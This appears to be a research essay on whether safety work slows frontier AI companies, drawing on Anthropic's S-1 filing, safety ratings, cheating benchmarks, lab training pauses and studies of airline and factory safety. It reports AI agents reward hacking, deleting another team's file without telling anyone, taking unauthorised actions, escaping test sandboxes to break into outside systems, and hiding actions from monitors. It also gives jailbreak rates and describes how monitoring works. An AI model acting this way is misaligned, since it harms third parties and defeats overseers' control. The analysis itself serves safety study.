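Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) contains the company's accounts and is also the most detailed statement of how safety fits into its business. On the cover pages, the company presents its unusual structure as a sign of its commitment to safety. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

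The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can generally elect a majority of the board. The founders will together hold 50.1% of the voting power on most other shareholder votes. This structure could protect a large safety budget from investors who want higher profits, but it doesn't require one, since the directors decide how to balance the three aims.

Risk factors take up about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's S-1 filing, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic tells investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also says that its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. A misaligned model could sabotage that work or introduce faults into the training of later models.

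Anthropic adds that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their aims, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". This is another instance of the technical trade-off, and it limits how far AI can make safety research cheaper, because a company that uses models to do the work has to spend some of the savings on checking them.

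Safety can also reduce a company's sales. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, because those purposes could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned the dispute may do "significant reputational harm" however it ends, and that customers may delay purchases or demand extra protections in their contracts.

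Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound like a normal company. He concludes that it will bring in outside evaluators even if others don't, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. In his reading, the company's core plan is for AI to improve itself, and Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it fails.

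If he is right, the filing fits the competition view well. But a company selling shares has reasons to list every danger that might lead to a lawsuit, and to reassure buyers about profits. The filing is better evidence of what Anthropic thinks it must tell investors than of what it would do in a crisis.

Mowshowitz also says that Anthropic has raised \$141 billion and still holds \$131 billion. Its remaining cash is about 13 times what it spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. If its safety researchers don't have enough chips, Anthropic can't easily blame a lack of money, but it could blame a chip shortage, since demand for its compute usually exceeds supply.

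### How outsiders rate safety

The Safety Index covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. The researchers collected evidence until 3 June 2026 from published documents, test results and the survey. Seven experts then graded each company in each area, choosing for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The Future of Life Institute averaged their grades, counting an A as 4 and an F as 0.

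| Company | Score, July 2026 | Grade | Previous grade (winter 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not graded |

The letters exaggerate some small differences. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02, and xAI missed a D- by 0.05.

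The index mostly measures what a company does and discloses, which may differ from how safe its systems are. Its indicators include whether the company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a public statement on superintelligence. A company with careful private practices and few publications would score badly. Only four indicators are standard safety tests of models, and Ren and colleagues found that scores on some such tests rise with a model's general ability.

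The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests how models behave on 17 benchmarks. The company keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them. One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, which is known as reward hacking. The published rate is an average over 25 scenarios, and 20 models have results so far.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating as tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent asked to free up space on a shared system deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report the deletion.

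GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. The next three models are also OpenAI's, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) ("OpenAI and Anthropic's AI agents cheat far less than competitors") adds that open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the worst.

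These rates are imprecise, with an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Because there are 25 scenarios, a model that always cheats in one and never in the others scores 4%, the same as a model that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. The difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7 is far too large to result from these problems, but the difference between the best OpenAI and Anthropic models may be partly due to chance.

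Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It has a written policy on conflicts of interest and publishes its results for each model, so outsiders can look for signs of favouritism.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures cheating differently. It uses another AI model to read each agent's reasoning and actions, and counts as cheating anything the agent does that breaks the rules or goes beyond the permitted scope. AISI treats its results as minimum estimates because the monitoring model can miss cases. Two testers using different methods can therefore report different rates for the same model even if it behaves the same way for both.

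### Whether the leaders score better

To compare safety with capability, I use the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. The index gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The coding tasks include real software changes, which count as successful if the project's maintainer would accept them. Tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of the index, which makes it harder for developers to raise their scores by training on the questions.

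In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest capability score on the Intelligence Index. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62, five points more than GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60. The table compares these scores with the safety ratings, but xAI's capability score dates from August and uses an older version of the index.

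| Company | Safety Index score | Best capability score | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | above 62 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 4.1% (same model) |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 62 (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 0.8% (same model) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 60 (Gemini 4 Carbon) | 8.0–19.5% (Gemini 4 models) |
| xAI | 0.65 | 61 on the older index (Grok 4.6) | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind rank in the same order on capability as in the Safety Index. OpenAI and Anthropic swap places on cheating, but both do better than Google. The leaders therefore tend to score better on safety, and companies with worse ratings generally haven't overtaken them. In October, the best open model scored 46, so the open models from DeepSeek, which has an F, scored no higher than that.

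xAI is the main exception. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) uses the company's newer name, SpaceXAI. Grok 4.6 scored 61 in August, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and behind only Anthropic's models, which scored 62 and 63. Google DeepMind, with a C for safety, must therefore have been level with or behind a company that had received an F the month before.

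xAI looks even stronger if speed means the rate of improvement, as it does here, instead of a company's current position. Grok 4.6 gained five points on Grok 4.5 in just over a month, and 23 on Grok 4.3. Part of that gain may be catching up, since it is easier to reach a level that others have already shown to be possible. Still, someone who compared only rates of improvement could conclude that the least careful company is the fastest.

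A company's position can also change with the mix of tests in an index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall on Epoch AI's own capability index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on 164. On programming, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. Both models came before the ones in the table.

These scores cover only released models. Anthropic kept its Mythos-class models from general release for about four months, so a public ranking would have made it look slower than it was. Safeguards can also lower a score. In August, Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5 with its fallback system on, so a weaker model could answer some of the questions. Both effects make careful companies look less capable, but Anthropic still ranked first.

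Other features of the two indexes also make their scores more likely to agree. The Intelligence Index bases 5% of its score on how well a model avoids inventing answers, which many people would count as safety. The Safety Index gives credit for long reports and outside testing, which rich companies can more easily afford. Money can therefore raise a company's scores on both indexes, even if safety work slows every company down.

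### Differences between one company's models

A company's rating can hide large differences between its models. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, a larger gap than the one between GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7. Even within the Gemini 4 family, Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs, more than twice Neon's rate, although Gray Swan's reports on the two models are dated only six days apart.

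Anthropic's models differ too, with Claude Opus 5 cheating in 14.1% of runs and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. Opus 5.5 is also very capable, scoring 59 on the November Intelligence Index, so this model combines safety with capability. But nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much staff time, compute or delay the improvement took.

Models don't always become safer from one version to the next. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that, with some safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra took unauthorised actions more often than earlier OpenAI models. Its successor has the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's list. The two results come from different tests, so they don't show that OpenAI fixed the fault.

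A model can also do well on one kind of safety and badly on another. Gray Swan tests whether hidden instructions, for instance in a web page, can take control of an agent. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting these attacks, even though they cheated more often than OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

Even the leaders' safeguards against biological weapons sometimes fail in tests. Gray Swan got past the safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra in 2.9% of single attempts, and those of Gemini 4 Neon in 6.2%. These low rates don't mean that a determined attacker will fail, because an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed, someone who tried 20 times would have a 45% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and a 72% chance against Neon. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker may learn from failures and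 a company may block the account.

### What so few companies can show

Nine companies are too few to measure how closely safety and capability go together. If all nine were scored on both and the correlation were 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.07 to 0.93. The true relationship could therefore be almost absent or very strong. With only three companies, as in the matching part of the table, two unrelated rankings would agree completely one time in six.

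Testing more models doesn't solve this. Gray Swan's 20 models come from far fewer developers, and models from the same developer often share data, methods and staff. The seven that cheated least all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, so they are closer to two pieces of evidence about companies than to seven.

Comparing each company with itself over time avoids some of the problems with comparing rich and poor companies. Between winter 2025 and July 2026, the Safety Index grades of four of the eight companies graded both times fell, three stayed the same and only Meta's rose. Models became much more capable over the same period, so the lower grades are consistent with speed coming at the expense of safety. However, the institute had added indicators on military use and on how companies handle major incidents. Some of the lower grades may reflect these additions, or higher expectations among the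 reviewers.

The reviewers also recorded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approach certain dangers. This fits the competition view, and some of the companies cited what competitors might do. These four companies have the highest grades, so ranking well hasn't stopped companies from weakening such promises.

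A company can have both the best safety grade in the industry and the most capable public model, so today's better safety practices don't prevent a company from leading. DeepSeek's results suggest that a company with poor practices can still be slow, and xAI's suggest that one can be fast. The comparison doesn't show how fast Anthropic would have been with less safety work, or how much more safety work would have slowed xAI.

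The data also include no company with a high standard of safety. The best overall grade is a C+, and no company scored above a D+ in existential safety, which covers plans for controlling very powerful AI. The table therefore compares companies with modest safeguards to companies with very weak ones. A company might move from an F to a C+ quickly but need years to get from a C+ to an A, which no company has yet done.

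## What happened when companies shortened testing or paused training

When a company cuts its tests short or stops a training run, its pace changes within weeks, while its wealth, staff and chips stay much the same. These episodes are therefore better evidence of how much safety work slows a company down than comparisons between companies are. The evidence is still imperfect, because managers decide when to hurry and when to stop, and outsiders learn the details mostly from the company or from employees who disagreed.

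### Tests that had to fit a launch date

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. Two months later, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet a launch date its leaders had chosen, and had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. A spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for staff. A member of the testing team said a week was enough to finish the tests, but that this was not the best way to do them.

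The Wall Street Journal gave a fuller account that September. Executives wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference, so the safety staff had nine days for testing. They worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check their results. According to the Journal, a later analysis found that the model was more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI's safety report, published in August, rated the model's persuasiveness "medium", which was low enough for release.

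The launch date was the main constraint. More staff would have helped, since two and a half times as many people could have put in the same hours by working eight-hour days. But the team could only double-check results after getting them, so it also needed a later date. OpenAI timed the launch for the day before Google's conference, as the competition view predicts, but it didn't have to. The model already existed, so waiting two more weeks would have lost OpenAI publicity and some early sales but barely slowed its development work.

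In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that short testing periods had become more common at OpenAI. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023. For newer models, staff and outside groups sometimes had only days, and some testers of its o3 model had less than a week. People familiar with the tests said testers had too little time and too few resources, and blamed pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI replied that automated tests and other efficiencies had shortened the work, and its head of safety systems said the company balanced speed and thoroughness well.

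If OpenAI was right, it could run equally good tests in less time. But one person who tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers had found some dangerous abilities only after two months of work. To find the same abilities within a week, they would have to work more than eight times as fast. Automation could plausibly speed up a fixed list of questions that much, but it is less likely to do so for an open-ended search, in which a tester looks at one result before deciding what to try next.

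The complaint about resources supports the view that the trade-off is a budget choice, because OpenAI could have paid for more testing without delaying its launches. Neither newspaper could show how much danger the shorter tests missed.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies' written safety policies also account for competition. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards a model needs at each level of danger. Since April 2025, it has allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

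This provision makes most sense for misuse, because refusing to help criminals prevents little extra harm if they can already get the same dangerous help from a rival's model. It makes much less sense for loss of control, because a second model that escapes its developers adds to the danger from the first.

The same update removed persuasion, the ability at issue in the dispute over GPT-4o, from the dangers the framework covers. Fortune (2025) quotes a critic who accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was happy overall that the framework had been updated.

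Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also promises in the framework to "halt further development" if a model reaches the "Critical" level of risk, until the company has specified safeguards and security standards strict enough for that level. Read literally, the promise lets OpenAI resume once it has written down adequate standards, even if it has not yet shown that the model meets them. The promise is voluntary, although the EU's AI Act requires leading developers to have a policy of this kind.

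Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training, delay releases, or both, whenever its safety procedures couldn't keep up with its models. It dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026. Time magazine reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic could therefore continue if its leaders believed it was behind, even if they considered the risk significant.

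In August, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, asking them to honour their promises and pause. Mowshowitz reproduces the letter in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. The letter quotes Anthropic's 2023 promise, which the company had dropped about six months earlier, and Meta's 2025 promise to stop development if a model reaches the critical level of risk and Meta can't reduce the danger.

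These promises were a poor guide to what the companies did. Nine months after giving up its commitment to pause, Anthropic delayed a training run. OpenAI paused training before concluding that any of its models was at the Critical level, and said it needed an approach that went beyond its framework.

### Four slowdowns in 2026

| | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
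| Anthropic holds back Claude Mythos | The model's skill at hacking | General release | Use inside Anthropic and by selected organisations | About four months |
| OpenAI's first pause | A break-in by its agents, then signs that a coming model was dangerously good at hacking | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Smaller training runs and tests | Two weeks, and longer for the largest planned run |
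| OpenAI's second pause | An agent reached the internet during training | Training, testing and tool use of the most capable models | Attacks by AI agents on OpenAI's own defences | Up to 11 days |
| Anthropic delays its next model | No incident, according to Anthropic | Pretraining of the next frontier model | Smaller-scale research and sales of current models | At least six weeks |

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the model had taught itself to find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. The news prompted the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for new models. By then Anthropic had held the model back for about two months, so at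 least the first part of the delay looks like its own choice.

Anthropic lost sales and part of its lead because of the delay, but its own research may not have slowed. More money or staff might have shortened the delay. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on its cybersecurity safeguards only in the last month before the general launch, and it might have launched sooner if it had moved them in February.

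### OpenAI's two pauses

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into other companies' systems, including Hugging Face's. Axios reports that Altman said this had forced OpenAI to pause training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a second reason for slowing down: early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks.

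Right after the break-in, OpenAI stopped its research clusters from running frontier models in any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then decided about the other jobs one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success.

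OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the company announced all this on 18 August. Smaller runs continued so that researchers could study the models' behaviour and check the safeguards. Many jobs involving Astra still had to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first.

OpenAI says that the security work "has incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but doesn't quantify either. Its new monitoring system will keep using compute now that the pause is over. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. The company estimates that this takes about 20% as much compute as the activity it monitors.

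If OpenAI monitored everything its capability researchers ran, and took the compute from the same budget, the researchers would have a sixth less compute. Research would slow by about 9% under Gan's square-root assumption, or by about 5% if OpenAI monitored half of it. This is a budget trade-off, because extra chips for monitoring would remove the slowdown.

The overhead may also fall, as it did for Anthropic's classifiers, although OpenAI's system has the harder task of detecting a model that is trying to get around its safeguards. The investigators read the model's written reasoning where they can, but Fortune (2026) notes that this reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real motives.

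False alarms could also take time. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of detecting a serious problem, and if they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the run.

A month later, OpenAI had to stop again. On 20 September, an agent was practising search tasks on a stored copy of the web, with no access to the live internet. According to *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), a report by the news agency IANS, the agent found a gap in the filter that controls which web addresses a system can look up, and used the gap to reach a public chatbot. In its safety argument for the run, OpenAI had assumed that this was impossible, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

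OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. Before resuming, it required staff to confirm that they had closed the gap and to test the whole system with further attacks. During the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document a run's safety before continuing any reinforcement learning at the frontier.

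OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says the agents found previously unknown flaws, and that training resumed on 1 October after OpenAI fixed them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and ways for agents on separate tasks to communicate. The agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many companies use, so the work also benefited people outside OpenAI.

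The second pause is good evidence for the budget view. Many agents can search for different ways out at the same time, so a company with more chips can finish sooner. OpenAI found and fixed the flaws and restarted its most advanced training within 11 days.

The two pauses also give some support to the view that safety and speed go together. In August, OpenAI described new controls that should have stopped a single compromised job from reaching the internet. If OpenAI had attacked its own filters as hard in August as it did in September, it might have found the gap and avoided the second pause. A test that was certain to prevent an 11-day pause would have saved time if it took less than 11 days, and one that halved the chance of the pause would have saved time if it took less than five and a half.

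Reuters reports that METR, which tests AI models, and Redwood Research had also found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during an outside pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched all those that affected its safeguards in regular use, though the reviewers hadn't checked the fixes. Testers using existing methods could evidently find serious faults, so OpenAI probably had slack.

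OpenAI paused both times mainly because it had to repair the environments in which it trained and tested its models. It had just learned that the models could get out of them, and continuing without changes would have been reckless even for a company that cared only about its own business. But OpenAI did choose how much to stop. In September, it stopped every comparable job, though it could have paused only the run that had failed.

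Anthropic responded differently to its own incidents that summer. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access during testing, after someone accidentally connected them to the internet. In August, the company published a 186-page risk report and argued that it didn't need to pause work on its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic had less to repair, because its models hadn't escaped from a closed environment as OpenAI's had. But the contrast suggests that an incident alone doesn't determine whether a company pauses.

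OpenAI also stopped rolling out a new model because of safety concerns, according to the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Like Anthropic's delay with Mythos, this affected customers but not necessarily the company's own research.

### Anthropic delays its next model

In November, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next frontier model until January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay and that "we undertook it proactively, to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". The company wants to use the time to protect the model's weights (the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it) and to improve the model's alignment. Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress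 by January.

*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) describes other steps the company took at the same time. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers against misuse, and limited its internal use of one model until it had tested that model further. It also adopted a rule requiring its researchers to wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to make AI more capable.

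Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams responsible for pretraining, reinforcement learning and running the models to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already moved dozens of others from the same teams in recent months. In six weeks, 100 people do about eleven and a half person-years of work. Anthropic hasn't said how much money the delay will cost.

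This is the clearest case of a company slowing its training by choice, although Anthropic was also under pressure. Critics had just published their statement against it, and Amodei was asking Congress to regulate the pace of AI. He presented the measures as first steps towards following his own proposals, so they also helped him argue for a law. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", and distinguishes that from delaying one training run.

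The case fits both the time view and the budget view. Anthropic had plenty of cash, so it could have kept to its November date if money alone could have made the model safe enough. It didn't, which suggests that some of the security and alignment work had to be finished first. But the company also moved people off its pretraining teams, which could have delayed the run even if the safety work needed no extra time. Hiring experienced researchers at short notice is harder than buying chips, so a rich company can still face a budget trade-off in staff.

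### How much time the delays gain

The AI Futures Project expects the six-week delay to have a much smaller effect than a 14-day wait. Lifland reports that in the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, although he thinks this is a slight underestimate. A 14-day wait would postpone AI that fully automates AI research by about two weeks, and AI that automates nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks, if the company kept up the practice throughout the period of rapid progress.

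The difference arises because Anthropic's staff can keep developing better methods with their existing models during the six weeks, then use those methods when the big run starts. The six-week delay also happens only once, while AI still contributes fairly little to research, whereas the 14-day wait applies to each new model, including later ones that would speed up research much more.

A simple formula shows how this works. Suppose researchers have to do without a new model for $w$ days. If their pace is $r_0$ with the old model and would be $r_1$ with the new one, they lose

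$$w\left(1 - \frac{r_0}{r_1}\right)$$

days of progress. If the new model would make research 6% faster, doing without it for 42 days loses 2.4 days. If each new model doubles the pace of research, a 14-day wait loses seven days every time. After two such models, the company is two weeks behind, and after four it is four weeks behind. The 6% and the doubling are illustrative, and the AI Futures Project's own model is more detailed, with wide uncertainty around its median results.

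Amodei seems to expect a larger effect. According to Rojas, he wrote that smaller-scale research would make up "some (but far from all) of the delay", whereas losing only two to three days out of 42 means making up about 94% of it. Amodei is probably referring to when the next model will be ready, while the AI Futures Project estimates when AI becomes dangerous, which may be several models later. If they mean the same thing, at least one is badly wrong about how much research depends on large training runs.

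The delay's usefulness depends on the kind of safety work. Security staff who must protect the weights before training begins get a full six weeks, but alignment researchers who need to solve a problem before AI becomes dangerous get only a few extra days, unless the people who joined them help them work faster. In the AI Futures Project's model, then, the delay barely slows Anthropic, so it also provides little of the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

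The 14-day wait could gain more time, but Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment, and the estimate assumes that it continues. The 60-to-90-day wait Amodei recommends for legislation would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. That estimate generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. A law that covered only models with "significantly greater capabilities", as Amodei proposes, would presumably gain less time, because companies could use smaller improvements immediately. Lifland also values the 14-day rule as practice for longer waits.

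### Whether one company can stop alone

*Pacing the Frontier*, which was signed by employees, says that competitive pressure discourages any company from slowing down alone. But it doesn't make every pause impossible, since OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down without an agreement. At the time, each was preparing to sell shares or had just begun to, and Mills notes that both faced pressure to keep offering better models to justify valuations in the trillions of dollars.

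The pauses were short, though, and the companies kept selling their existing models. Smaller-scale research also continued during OpenAI's first pause and Anthropic's delay. Mowshowitz observed in August that OpenAI had no interest in an extended pause and that Altman still meant to release Astra soon. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level and said it would need stronger safeguards for release. The promise to halt development at that level had led to new standards within weeks, and OpenAI was already preparing to launch the model.

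Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks companies should stop even without an agreement. He considers the situation so dangerous that stopping is rational for each company by itself, and he thinks one company's decision to stop makes it easier for others to follow. Mowshowitz didn't agree in August, but said he was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

The order of events gives Irving's second point only weak support. Days before OpenAI announced its first pause in August, Anthropic had argued that it didn't need to slow down. Three months later, it delayed its own training. OpenAI's example may have made the delay easier, but so may the faster progress since the summer, which Amodei had given in September as a reason to slow down. Models of competition make different predictions about how rivals respond to one firm's restraint. These pauses were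 too brief to test those predictions, because neither company stopped training for long enough to let a rival release a clearly better model.

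## Evidence on speed and safety from other industries

Only a handful of companies build frontier AI, and none has yet caused a catastrophe, so their records can't show how money or pressure changes the chance of one. Researchers who study airlines, factories and medicines can compare hundreds of firms or products and count accidents over decades.

### When money is short

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 US passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. She compared each airline's accidents with its previous year's operating margin (profit before interest and tax, as a share of revenue). Using the previous year matters because accidents are expensive and would themselves lower the margin in the year they happened. She also allowed for flight length, foreign and Alaskan routes, experience, and anything that affected all airlines in a given year.

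An airline with a profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) had 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 per million departures. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 15% fewer accidents to slightly more. But the link became stronger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with its own average, so it doesn't arise just because some managers are good at both profits and safety.

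The link also depended on an airline's size. When Rose compared each airline with itself over time, her estimates implied that the same rise in profit margin reduced accidents by about 19% at small airlines, 13% at medium ones and 5% at large ones, though the last figure is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. She suggests that the largest airlines may have found it easier to raise money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may have held them more closely to its rules. The leading AI companies can also raise money easily, so a good or bad year may have little effect on their safety work. However, no regulator inspects them as closely as the FAA inspects airlines.

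Rose also found no rise in accident risk after the US government stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978, which exposed airlines to more competition. The FAA's safety rules stayed in force throughout, so airlines competed on price while following common safety rules, as AI companies don't yet do.

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, studied injuries using 43,721 yearly records from 25,380 US workplaces, belonging to 2,251 firms, between 2002 and 2009. When a firm's debt rose by 22% of its assets (one standard deviation), injuries at its workplaces were 5.6% higher the following year, and injuries that kept people off work were 6.5% higher. That is a larger effect than earlier researchers had estimated for a safety inspection that ends in a fine. Debt in later years had no such link with injuries, which makes it less likely that the injuries caused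 the debt.

Firms with more cash had fewer injuries, but this link disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time. So they looked for events that changed some firms' cash for reasons unrelated to safety, and compared those firms' workplaces with similar ones at other firms.

| Event | Firms affected | Implied change in injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A 2004 tax holiday on profits brought home from abroad | Firms with foreign profits | 8.7% fewer |
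| The credit crisis of 2007–08 | Firms with a lot of debt due within a year | 11.9% more |
| Swings in the price of oil | Non-oil workplaces of oil companies | 8.4% fewer when prices rose |

The last column scales each result to the same change in yearly cash flow, about 15% of a firm's assets. None of the three tests is conclusive alone. The firms in the crisis comparison already differed before the crisis, and the oil test covers only 19 companies. However, the three events affected different firms, so some other cause is unlikely to have produced the same pattern each time.

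*Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that workplaces become more dangerous after a firm breaks the terms of a loan and its creditors press it to cut costs.

These results modestly support the view that safety depends on budgets, since a large change in cash altered injuries by only about a tenth. They also come from a field where managers know how to spend money on safety. A factory can replace worn machines, train its staff or hire more supervisors. An AI company can likewise buy more testing, but it can't buy a proven method for keeping a much more capable model under control.

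Some factory safety measures reduce speed no matter how much money the firm has. Cohn and Wardlaw mention a plant where the aluminium company Alcoa limited forklifts to four miles an hour, and procedures that keep a faulty machine switched off until someone has repaired it properly. A firm can buy a second machine to avoid losing production, but it still can't use the first until the repair is done.

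They also found that firms were worth 6.1% less after a one-standard-deviation rise in injuries. This fits the view that safety pays for itself, although they caution that bad management could cause both the injuries and the lower value. Much of the loss probably comes from workers demanding higher pay for dangerous jobs. An AI company's employees can do the same, but most people harmed by an AI catastrophe would have no contract with the company to renegotiate.

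### When a target is close

Madsen, a researcher at Brigham Young University, studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when they were doing much better or much worse than in the recent past. BYU reports that the likelihood of an accident fell by 7% for every 10% that an airline's results differed from its profit goal, in either direction. This suggests that safety doesn't depend on money alone. A possible reason for the pattern is that managers just short of a goal can still reach it by cutting something, while those far below it can't.

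Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, found the same kind of pattern in other industries. Stock analysts forecast each company's profits, and investors punish even small misses. eBay's shares fell 22% when it missed its forecast for the fourth quarter of 2004 by one cent. Companies that just reach their forecasts therefore probably include many whose managers strained to do so. Caskey and Ozel compared these companies with those that missed or easily beat their forecasts, using 35,350 yearly workplace records from 868 firms between 2002 and 2011, according to an article they wrote that was reposted by Metroforensics (2017).

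Injury rates were about 12% higher at companies that had only just met earnings expectations. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), Caskey and Ozel describe two ways that trying to meet expectations can lead to injuries. Some companies cut spending that managers can easily postpone, which may include training and supervision. At others, employees produced more, probably by working faster or longer. The first is a budget trade-off, but the second would remain even if the safety budget stayed the same, because hurried workers don't have time for precautions.

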